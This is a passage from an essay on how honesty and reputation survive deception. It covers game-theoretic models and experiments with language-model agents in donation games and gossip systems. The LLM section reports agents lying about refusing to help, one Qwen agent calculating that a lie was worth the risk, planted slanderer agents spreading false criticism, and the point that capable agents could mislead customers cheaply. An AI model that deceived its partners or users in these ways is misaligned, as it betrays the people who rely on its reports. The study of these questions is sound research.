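The buyer can work this out too. If honest advisers sometimes withhold recommendations, a recommendation is even more likely to come from a biased adviser, which gives honest advisers a stronger reason to warn. Once they always warn, their advice no longer depends on the test. Morris proved that if an adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information in equilibrium.

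Morris's adviser is benevolent but not dispositionally honest, because it will lie for a good cause. An adviser that always reported its test result would recommend the jacket and end up with 44 percent trust, while one that gave a false warning would end up with 100 percent. A buyer that dropped advisers who seemed biased would therefore tend to drop the truthful one. Criticism looks honest here for the same reason that admitting to a stiff zip makes a jacket seller look honest, and an agent can exploit that appearance in both cases.

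### How accurate does a judge have to be?

In the earlier example of visible and hidden encounters, an agent that always helped gained 0.5 per encounter, and a calculating agent that helped only where others were likely to see gained 0.85. Suppose observers now also try to judge why agents help. In each encounter they expose a calculating agent with probability *s* and wrongly condemn a sincere one with probability *f*. Either way, the condemned agent loses *V*. The sincere agent then gains 0.5 − fV and the calculating one gains 0.85 − sV, so sincerity wins when

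(s − f) × V > 0.35

If *V* is 2, the difference between *s* and *f* has to be more than 0.175. The table compares two judges at that penalty:

| Judge | s | f | Sincere agent gains | Calculating agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Suspicious judge | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| Careful judge | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The careful judge misses three out of four calculating agents, but still makes sincerity the better strategy. The suspicious judge catches more than twice as many, yet leaves calculating agents better off than sincere ones. Accuracy is what matters. Condemning everyone more readily achieves nothing by itself, because it raises *s* and *f* together.

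A heavier penalty can't make up for poor judgement. With the suspicious judge, *V* would have to be more than 3.5 before sincere agents did better than calculating ones. At that penalty, a sincere agent would lose 1.25 per encounter. It would do better never to help, which earns 0 if an agent that never helps has no good reputation to lose. For sincerity to beat both calculating and never helping, *V* has to be more than 0.35/(s − f) and less than 0.5/f. Such a penalty exists only if *s* is more than 1.7 times *f*. A judge that meets this standard may soon stop meeting it if calculating agents get better at hiding their motives.

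Observers may also have reasons to accept a high *f*. In the model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people choose partners by watching who contributes to a joint effort, and some who don't contribute may have a good excuse. When observers are uncertain about someone's loyalty, they may demand a visible sacrifice even from a person who claims a legitimate excuse, and even if the sacrifice benefits nobody. Sincere agents with real excuses then lose their good reputations along with the others who don't contribute.

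A judge's accuracy depends on its evidence. Casual conversation may provide almost none, which would leave *s* close to *f*. One study of people is titled *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. Past behaviour provides more. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, a judge that condemned every student who had been mean by keeping £7 for themselves would have caught about 92 percent of those who later pocketed the money a stranger had entrusted to them, but it would also have condemned about 54 percent of those who returned it. The ratio of these figures is about 1.7, so if the same rates applied in the example, even this fairly strong evidence would barely be enough.

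## Can honest motives survive imitators?

The careful judge in the last example would lose its accuracy if agents copied whoever faked sincerity best. Sincere agents might still survive if faking is hard enough or takes enough resources.

### The advantage of blushing

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a conscience can benefit the person who has it. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but can gain a great deal from being known as a blusher when a deal requires trust. Frank extended the argument to other emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt can stop people from cheating when calculation favours it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

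Suppose two traders play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A trader with a conscience cooperates with anyone who seems to have one too, and protects itself by cheating everyone else. If blushes reveal who has a conscience, conscientious traders earn 3 from each other and 1 from the rest. Traders without a conscience earn 1 from everybody, so conscientious traders become more common.

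Some traders may be mimics, which look conscientious but always cheat. If mimics make up a share *m* of the traders who look conscientious, then in dealings among those traders, an honest one earns 3(1 − m) on average and a mimic earns 4(1 − m) + m. The mimic earns 1 more whatever *m* is, so mimics spread until looking conscientious is no longer evidence of honesty.

The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. Ten years later, he and Arthur Robson added that blushes and similar signals also evolve, so a theory can't assume that nobody learns to fake them. Binmore (2006) was also sceptical, and counted Frank's proposal among old arguments that he had thought were dismissed for good.

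In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank describes a society where honest and dishonest people coexist. This can happen if honest people check their partners only when there are enough cheats to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a reliable check lowers a trader's payoff by 0.6. Honest traders who check deal only with each other and get 3 minus 0.6, or 2.4. Those who trust everyone get 3*h* on average, where *h* is the honest share of the population, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 80 percent. Above that level, honest traders stop checking and cheats multiply. Below it, they check, the cheats can deal only with other cheats, and honesty recovers. The population therefore stays near 80 percent honest, but only as long as the check works.

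People may be poor at this kind of checking. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell measured how cooperative students were by having them play five games with anonymous partners, then had them choose partners from a group sitting in full view. They expected the choices to be no better than chance, but they were worse. In two series of experiments, students who had never cooperated went unchosen 7 and 8 percent of the time, compared with 23 and 21 percent for those who had cooperated in at least three of the five games. Only 13 of 132 students in one series and 14 of 102 in the other were that cooperative, so the exact figures are unreliable, but both series show the same pattern.

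In Myagkov and Orbell's model, cheats can be more popular than honest people only if they are more skilled at persuading than both judges are at seeing through them and honest people are at convincing others of the truth. An honest seller that makes no effort to seem honest can therefore lose customers to a dishonest one that does.

### What an agent wants and what it earns

Economists study these problems with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A seller may refuse to lie because it dislikes lying, but how many others copy it depends on what it earns. A dislike of lying can therefore spread if it makes buyers treat the seller better.

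Whether honest motives survive depends on whether other agents can see them. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that if agents see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in the traders' game means mutual cooperation. If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium in material payoffs, which here means that both traders cheat. A trader who preferred honesty would lose money, because others couldn't see that preference and reward it.

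If agents see each other's preferences nearly all the time, an outcome still has to be efficient to be stable. If they rarely see them, some inefficient outcomes that would be stable with invisible preferences no longer are. Friedman and Singh (2009) found that a taste for vengeance can remain viable in large groups even when others observe it imperfectly.

Dekel and his colleagues assumed that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2012) showed that moral preferences can survive even when others can't observe them, if agents tend to meet others with the same preferences. These moral preferences combine self-interest with a desire to do what would be best if everyone did the same. The stable weight on the moral part equals the degree to which agents with the same preferences meet each other.

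Suppose everyone in the traders' game cooperates and a few cheats arrive. If a cheat meets another cheat with probability *r* and a cooperator otherwise, it earns *r* + 4(1 − *r*) on average. This is less than the cooperators' 3 if *r* is more than one third. Cheats do badly when they meet each other, so no trader has to recognise another's motives. But imitators that mixed freely with honest traders would lower *r* and avoid this penalty.

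### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* gave the basic argument for why visible preferences should lead to efficient outcomes, in a setting where agents send signals. Suppose everyone in a population hunts hares alone and earns 3. Two hunters could earn 5 each by hunting a stag together, but anyone who tried it without a partner would earn nothing, so the population is stuck hunting hares.

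Then a few mutants appear with a signal that only they use and that doesn't lower their payoff. They hunt stags when they meet each other and hares when they meet anyone else. If they make up 1 percent of the population, their average payoff is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, slightly more than everyone else's, so they spread. Robson called this a secret handshake. It can upset any stable way of playing that has a lower payoff than another stable way, because the mutants lose nothing when they meet residents and gain when they meet each other. A new visible preference can serve as the signal.

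The argument fails if residents already use every available signal, because newcomers then have none left by which to recognise each other. The handshake also can't protect cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It may let a few cooperators find each other in a population of cheats, but later mutants can give the same signal and then cheat, earning 4 instead of 3. A stag hunter with a willing partner has no such incentive, because hunting hares would earn it only 3.

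### Putting a price on deception

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each agent's type consists of a preference, which can be any ranking of the game's outcomes, and a cognitive level. The cognitive level is a whole number that represents how good the agent is at deceiving others and avoiding deception. The lowest level doesn't reduce an agent's fitness, and each higher level reduces it more.

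An encounter works as follows:

1. Two agents from a large population meet at random to play a game.
2. If their levels differ, the one with the higher level may deceive the other, with a probability that depends on both levels. A deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and can make it believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then does whatever it prefers, given that belief.
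3. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them. Agents of equal level never deceive each other.
4. Each agent's success is its material payoff minus the cost of its level, and more successful types become more common.

A population is stable if small groups of newcomers never do better than the residents, whichever equilibrium they settle into with one another.

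Heller and Mohlin's first theorem is that in any stable population, agents with the highest level present play efficiently with each other, that is, they maximise their combined payoff. If they didn't, newcomers of the same level could behave exactly like them towards everyone else, play efficiently among themselves, and take over. This is the secret handshake again, and it works no matter how easy it is to deceive agents of lower levels.

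The second theorem covers generic games, in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff or the pair the same total. In a stable population playing such a game, every type plays efficiently with every other. Otherwise, two types would do better on average with their own kind than with each other. If one of them became slightly more common by chance, its members would meet each other more often and earn more, so it would keep growing and the population would not return to its original mixture.

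These theorems describe what a stable population would look like, but they don't guarantee that one exists. For that, Heller and Mohlin add the assumption that agents have some action that holds an opponent below the efficient payoff whatever it does. In the traders' game, cheating does this. They then compare two quantities. The deviation gain, *g*, is the most an agent can gain by departing from the efficient action while its partner sticks to it. The effective cost of deception, *c*, is

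c = the smallest value, over all levels above the lowest, of (cost of the level) / (its chance of deceiving the lowest level)

An efficient outcome is stable if and only if *g* is no greater than *c*.

In the traders' game, cheating a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, so *g* is 1. Suppose residents have the lowest level and a liar arrives with a higher one. When it manages to deceive a resident, it cheats and earns 4. When it fails, it cooperates and earns 3, because a resident that saw it meant to cheat would cheat too. Three examples show how the liar does if its level is the only one above the lowest:

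| Cost of the liar's level | Chance of deceiving | Effective cost, *c* | Liar's average payoff | Is cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.625 | 3.30 | No |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.95 | 3.05 | No |

Residents earn 3, so only the first liar fails to spread. If all three kinds of liar were possible, the most efficient one would set *c*, which is why the formula takes the smallest value. A population can be safe from mediocre liars and still be invaded by a few very good ones, even if those need more resources to lie. Liars also spread more easily when cheating earns more. If cheating a cooperator earned 5.5 instead of 4, *g* would be 2.5 and even the first liar would spread.

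When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest level of ability, because greater ability brings no benefit when all agents do the same thing. The population stays honest even though no one is good at spotting lies. When *g* is greater than *c*, no stable population exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might then cycle forever between long stretches of naive cooperation and periods in which liars of various levels coexist.

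Deception can also become permanent where one agent's gain is always another's loss. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population playing rock-paper-scissors, where the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Nearly everyone gives up 1 point for the ability to deceive. These skilled deceivers mostly meet each other and break even, so with that point subtracted they do almost as badly as if they had lost every round. The few naive agents do no better, because they nearly always lose. If all the agents were honest, none would have to give up the point, but a newcomer without the skill would lose to almost everybody it met.

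### Efficient behaviour without honest motives

Heller and Mohlin's result is encouraging about behaviour, but much less so about motives. To show that cooperation can be stable, they use residents who are exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating when a partner cooperates, but who want to punish a partner that does anything else. These residents cooperate with each other, but they don't value cooperation for its own sake.

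A resident that preferred cooperating with cooperators would be easier to exploit than an indifferent one. Suppose a newcomer of the same level cheats one time in a hundred. The resident knows this, because it can see the newcomer's preferences, but it may still want to cooperate with a partner that cooperates 99 times in a hundred. If it does, the newcomer averages 3.01 and the resident 2.97. However strong its preference, the resident would tolerate cheating if it were rare enough, so a population containing such residents isn't stable under Heller and Mohlin's definition. An indifferent resident avoids this because the slightest risk of cheating makes it want to punish.

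An efficient population, like a cooperative one, can still be dishonest. Efficiency here depends only on the payoffs of the two agents playing, so a population of sellers could settle on a lie that harms only their customers.

Selection might also produce good conduct without any preference behind it. Most models of the indirect approach allow agents to have preferences but not to follow fixed rules. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds agents that commit to an action, and finds that concern for others' payoffs is then no longer uniquely stable. The earlier predictions hold again when agents face many kinds of situation and complicated strategies carry a penalty. This is plausibly because one preference can guide an agent through many games, while fixed rules have to cover each game separately. If so, honest motives are most likely to survive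 where agents face many kinds of situation rather than repeating the same transaction.

### How well must agents read each other?

In the basic model, agents see each other's preferences perfectly whenever neither deceives the other. This is a strong assumption, even for AI agents that could inspect one another's internals. Heller and Mohlin relax it by letting each agent see the other's preferences with probability *p* and otherwise learn nothing. For any *p* below 1, mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, no matter how much effort deception takes. If *p* is also above 0, mutual cheating isn't stable either, so the population never settles.

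This is partly because the residents are indifferent about cheating a cooperator, so they will want to cheat a partner they can't read as soon as there is any chance that the partner is a cheat. A firm preference for cooperating would solve that problem but leave them open to newcomers that cheat rarely.

A population that never settles might still cooperate and be mostly honest most of the time, like Frank's traders, who hover around 80 percent honest. Heller and Mohlin suggest that studying such cases may require a weaker definition of stability or a model of how the population changes over time.

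Efficient outcomes are stable at any *p* and any cost of deception when they are also equilibria in material payoffs, as in the stag hunt, because a liar gains nothing by departing from them. This favours arrangements that make telling the truth more profitable than lying, such as a guarantee that costs a dishonest seller more than its lie would earn. These arrangements produce strategic honesty, which imitators can't undermine because imitating it means telling the truth.

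### What deception costs

Heller and Mohlin represent skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception with one number, because both depend on understanding what others think and want. But an agent may be better at one than the other, as in Myagkov and Orbell's model. If detection were much easier to acquire than deception, honest agents might protect themselves even when lying took little effort. If detection were much harder to acquire, a population might need a larger *c* than the theorem suggests. Heller and Mohlin leave this to future work.

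Other assumptions in Heller and Mohlin's model favor liars. A successful deceiver can make its victim believe anything, and victims never learn from the false stories that others have heard. Heller and Mohlin expect the model's stable populations to remain so if deception is less powerful. Agents in the model also have no reputation to lose by lying.

Their most important assumption may be that any increase in the ability to deceive takes extra resources, because brains use a lot of energy and time spent learning to deceive can't be spent learning something else. Neither reason clearly applies to an AI agent whose owner already wants it to be as capable as possible. An agent that understands customers well enough to serve them may also understand them well enough to mislead them. If the ability to deceive comes with skills the owner would pay for anyway, it takes almost no extra resources,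 and even a small gain from lying is enough to make cooperation unstable.

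## Can language-model agents cooperate through reputation and gossip?

In most of the models so far, agents follow simple rules, and the rules that earn higher payoffs become more common. Language models learned from human writing, which is full of gossip, gratitude and revenge, so they may behave in ways that can't be predicted from the payoffs alone. Since 2024, researchers have had them play donation games, trade in small markets and talk about one another.

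### Strategies handed down in words

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a donation game over ten generations. Each generation had 12 agents running the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In every round a donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. A donor could see what share the recipient had last given to someone else, what share that earlier partner had given before that, and so on, going back up to three rounds.

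After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions for themselves.

Only the groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably grew richer over the generations, which in this game means they gave more. GPT-4o's groups gave less and less, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's made gains in several runs and then lost them. Even Claude's groups succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold is bound to stop cooperating, though five runs are too few to establish that.

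The strategies became more elaborate as they passed from agent to agent. A first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 percent and then roughly matched what others had given. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 percent, gave different weights to the last three donations it could see, and cut its gift to anyone who had given less than 24 percent. It also planned to give more in the last 14 percent of rounds, but it could never do so because nobody told the agents how long the game would last. Selection on wealth didn't remove this clause because it never took effect. GPT-4o's opening gifts, by contrast, fell from 20 percent to 6 percent.

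In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups rarely punished recipients this way and did somewhat better when they had the option. Gemini's agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Newer models have long since replaced all three, and the agents in each group all ran the same model, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's agents. But the experiment showed that under the same selection rules, one population can become generous and another stingy, depending on the model and a few early choices.

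### Scores, gossip and broken ties

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents an accurate record of who had given what. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had agents build the record themselves, using a system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner in words and scores it from −1 to 1, then does the same for itself. If the partner pleased or displeased it, the agent may tell another agent, which then revises its own opinion of the partner. Agents also decide whether to keep each other as contacts.

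Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with twenty agents running GPT-4o mini in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could then break the promise. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the share of agents cooperating in the last five rounds.

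| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Most of the effect came from reputations. But removing reputations also removed each agent's description of its own standing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing other agents' records from the effect of being regularly reminded that one has a reputation to lose. Some agents also started with prosocial preferences, which helped cooperation somewhat.

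The investment game comes closest to testing honesty, since a trustee that keeps its promise has told the truth about what it would do. But the investor always saw how much the trustee returned and could score the trustee accordingly, so a trustee could have kept its promise only to protect its reputation.

About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with people's taste for negative gossip. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because about 85 percent of agents were taking part by the end, so truthful gossips would have had mostly good things to report. The analysis measured the tone of the messages, not their accuracy. If language models praise agents that don't deserve it, cooperation could suffer, because in Giardini and Vilone's simulation it fell most when agents mistook bad reports for good ones.

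### Gossip that makes helping pay

Gossip probably added little in RepuNet because agents could meet the same partners again and learn about them directly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a system called ALIGN, in which no two agents meet twice. In its donation game, only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help its next partner.

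Zhu and colleagues first worked out when helping can be in an agent's own interest. They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no agent could gain by departing at any point in the game. They proved four propositions:

1. If everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for all agents to refuse every time, even if everyone sees every act. Nobody can reward help in the last round, so agents refuse then. Help in the round before therefore can't earn a reward either, and so on back to the start.
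2. If the game never ends but only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, the only equilibrium is again for everyone to refuse, because no future partner will know who helped.
3. If the game never ends and everyone sees every act, an equilibrium with cooperation exists as long as agents care enough about the future.
4. The same is true if other agents see only the recipients' public messages.

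"Enough" has an exact meaning in the last two cases. Let *γ* be the discount factor, which is how much an agent values a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. Agents alternate between donating and receiving. A donor that always helps, and that others help in turn, can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses gets no help from then on and earns 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if

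γ ≥ c/b

This is close to Nowak and Sigmund's condition for image scoring, with patience in place of the probability that others know an agent's record. Every agent refusing to cooperate also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't settle whether real agents will use gossip to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by having groups of nine agents play the donation game. They set *b* to 5 and *c* to 1, which makes the threshold for *γ* 0.2. Each agent was a donor four times, and the prompts told agents to care only about maximising their own long-run payoff. The table shows how often donors helped. The discount factor *γ* was 0.99 except in the last column, so helping could be in a donor's interest only in the second column of results.

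| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

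Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from never helping to always helping. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. They conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives, while chat models sometimes cooperate when it can't benefit them. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini fit this description almost perfectly, but Kimi-K2 doesn't, because it helped about half the time even when future payoffs hardly counted.

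The prompts in these tests also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated every time without that explanation. When Zhu and colleagues instead removed the agents' own notes about past rounds, those two models still cooperated almost every time, but Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether.

Reviews had a similar effect in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where good products cost sellers 1 more to make than poor ones. Sellers running DeepSeek Reasoner made good products 11 percent of the time without reviews and 99 percent of the time with them. Buyers chose to pay for customised products 8 percent of the time without reviews and 95 percent with them. These buyers always learned the quality of what they had bought, so their reviews could warn others at once. Someone who buys a jacket in a shop might not learn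 its quality until they wear it in the rain.

### Nothing to gain from the truth

The proof of the fourth proposition assumes that recipients report truthfully, but they have little reason to. Others treat an agent according to what earlier recipients reported about it, not what it reports about donors, so it earns the same whatever it posts. Telling the truth is optimal only in the weak sense that no lie would earn more. The agent is like the speaker in the analysis of human gossip who has no stake in either the listener or the target.

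The strategy in the proof is also subject to the scoring dilemma, because a donor that refuses to help a known cheat loses its good reputation if the refusal is truthfully reported. Simple standing would avoid this problem.

Most of the agents' messages praised donors that had helped, and the reasoning models mostly criticised those that had refused. One o4-mini agent explained that praise "supports a norm of generosity", which would raise its own future payoffs. Some messages were false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped it. Neither agent stood to gain from its false message, so these may have been mistakes rather than lies.

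The messages seem to work partly because language models already know what praise and criticism mean. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 whose meaning the agents had to guess, cooperation fell from 98 to 20 percent with o4-mini and from 94 to 10 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompts explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini returned to 99 percent. The strongest models did as well with these explained signals as with full messages, but four of the eight models still cooperated less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that signals can't fully replace words, though some of those gaps could be due to chance, because each model had only five runs and results varied widely between them.

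ALIGN's agents also faced two slanderers, which never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the slanderers. The more capable agents compared public reports with their own experience and learned to ignore the false ones. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how much the slander reduced the honest agents' earnings. These slanderers were also easy to expose because they cheated everyone they met. An agent that helped reliably and lied only about its closest rival would leave far less evidence.

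In another variant, donors could post their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's. Zhu and colleagues report how often donors helped and how often their accounts were true. If every false account came from a donor that had refused and claimed to have helped, these figures also imply how often each model lied about a refusal:

| Model | Helped | Gave a true account | Refusals lied about |
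|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | about half |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 73% | 88% | under half |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | about a third |
| Kimi-K2 | 22% | 49% | about two thirds |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | nearly all |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | about two thirds |

An agent that has just helped someone has no reason to lie about it, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' claim that the strong reasoning models are highly honest. DeepSeek Reasoner never refused to help, so the test can't show whether it would have admitted to a refusal. GPT-4o mini gave a true account 91 percent of the time, but it seems to have lied about nearly every refusal.

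Before lying, one Qwen agent reasoned that the recipient would contradict it, but that other agents might not know whom to believe so early in the game, so saving 1 unit was worth the risk. But groups of Qwen agents all reasoned their way to refusing to cooperate, and they earned nothing.

### Calculation or habit?

DeepSeek Reasoner helped more often when the future mattered more. It never helped when *γ* was 0.1, helped 80 percent of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. In one explanation at 0.5, it estimated that cooperating was worth about 2, which matches the formula. Strategic honesty would produce the same pattern in truth-telling. This implies that good conduct under gossip is no evidence of good conduct without it, since the same model helped or didn't depending on *γ*.

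However, the model had instructions to care only about its own payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model can pursue that goal skilfully, but not what it would do without those instructions.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) left the goal out of their main prompt. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in groups of six. Most of the models were newer than ALIGN's. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with a probability the players knew.

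Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which wasted every unit they gave. Several models correctly identified which choice would earn more on average but still contributed about the same amount. Removing moral language from the prompt didn't change this. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

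These models seem to cooperate mostly out of habit. The habit resembles a disposition because it doesn't depend on what cooperation earns, but a single sentence about the player's goal weakened it in most of them. The comparison with ALIGN involves different games and instructions as well as newer and older models. Qwen3-235B appears in both studies, and Huynh and colleagues describe their version as having no separate thinking mode, which raises some doubt about whether it belongs among ALIGN's reasoning models.

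Selection can act against this habit. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so agents that contribute less always earn more on average than the rest of their group, unless they are certain to lose everything. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a single group of six in which agents copied those that earned more, the model that contributed least tended to replace the others, and groups then succeeded less often. In a larger population that formed new groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high.

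### How models judge others and choose partners

Reputation also depends on the rules agents use to judge what they hear. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge a donor who had helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation. The researchers varied the names and situations to make 43,200 examples.

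All but one model, Llama 2 7B, generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, which fits both image scoring and simple standing, but they disagreed on whether a donor could refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. Newer versions tended to excuse the refusal, moving towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Nearly all the models' verdicts also shifted with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the situation.

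Pires and colleagues then simulated people who play the donation game and adopt a model's judgements. When *b* was five times *c* and everyone shared the same opinions, people cooperated about 96 percent of the time under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's judgements therefore supported the most cooperation when opinions were shared, but almost none when people judged privately, as the theory of disagreement predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases.

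When Pires and colleagues told models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, the models shifted towards image scoring. This shift helps cooperation when opinions are private, but it can harm cooperation when opinions are shared and a model would otherwise have used simple standing. The models tested are now old. The rules extracted from them cover only the act and the recipient's reputation, so they don't show how models weigh a donor's motive.

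Language models may also choose partners on very thin evidence. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick a collaborator for a task from six candidates. They told the model that the candidates were equally capable and differed only in personality, and described each personality in two sentences. In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious candidate 69 percent of the time, the open-minded one 22 percent and the anxious, vigilant one 9 percent. It never chose the agreeable candidate, even in 225 further trials in which the model was given a personality too.

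No candidate in this experiment had a track record, and the experiment didn't involve honesty, so it doesn't show how much weight agents would give a description if the candidate had a history of lying. In a real market, any seller could describe itself as an agent that "reliably finishes what it starts", whether or not it was reliable. The descriptions in the experiment matched how the candidates behaved when Wang and colleagues tested them, but that match would probably not last if agents chose partners by description in an open market.

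### Learning reputation from scratch

Language models start with a concept of reputation. Agents without one have trouble learning why reputation matters, because the reward for a good deed comes late and from an agent that wasn't present. A donor's act changes what the recipient reports, the report changes how other agents treat the donor, and their acts lead to further reports. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of tracing these effects the influence attribution problem.

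One study examined a small neural network, not a language model, that joins an established population in a donation game. It can give any amount between 0 and 1, and it sends a signal between 0 and 1, with no preset meaning, about each agent that donates to it. Standard learning methods treated the delayed rewards as noise, and the network learned to act the same way whatever its partner's reputation, usually giving almost nothing.

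The new method first learns from public behaviour to predict how each other agent acts and judges. It then calculates how a slightly larger gift or a slightly kinder signal would change later reports and gifts, and adjusts the network to earn more. In a mixed group of conditional cooperators and agents that never gave, the learner earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have earned.

The learner came to praise some partners more than others because the cooperators in that group gave more when their own reputations were high. When Lin and colleagues had each pair meet only once in each role, the learner got back much less of the benefit of its praise. Its signals became constant, so they gave other agents no information, and its earnings fell to 79 percent of the full-cooperation level. It still considered reputations when deciding how much to give. The weakness in ALIGN's proof appears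 here in practice, since an agent that learns only from its own payoff has no reason to keep its gossip informative once gossip earns it nothing.

In *Gossip Agents*, from October 2026, Wu and Silva trained a population of simple learners together. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that changed every round. They cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds with reputation and consistently defected without it. How far opinions spread made little difference in this game, probably because agents soon observed most of the others directly. In the apple-harvesting game, reputation more than doubled what agents collected. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest but least equal harvest, possibly because an agent with a bad name had nowhere to rebuild its reputation.

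But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation directly to its reward. An agent gained 1 per round by defecting, while the difference between the best and worst possible reputations was worth 2 per round. A good reputation could therefore outweigh the gain from defecting even if other agents treated its owner no better. The agents didn't have to discover that reputation is useful, and the rules for judging one another were fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which agents learning from scratch never began to cooperate unless the experimenters added agents with fixed strategies or a bonus like Wu and Silva's.

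### Help that nobody could report

Most of these studies measured how often agents helped, gave or contributed, and in nearly all of them someone could respond to what an agent did. Donors in the ten-generation game knew that later partners would see their last gift. Agents without RepuNet could still meet the same partners again. Players facing a catastrophe saw what everyone had contributed.

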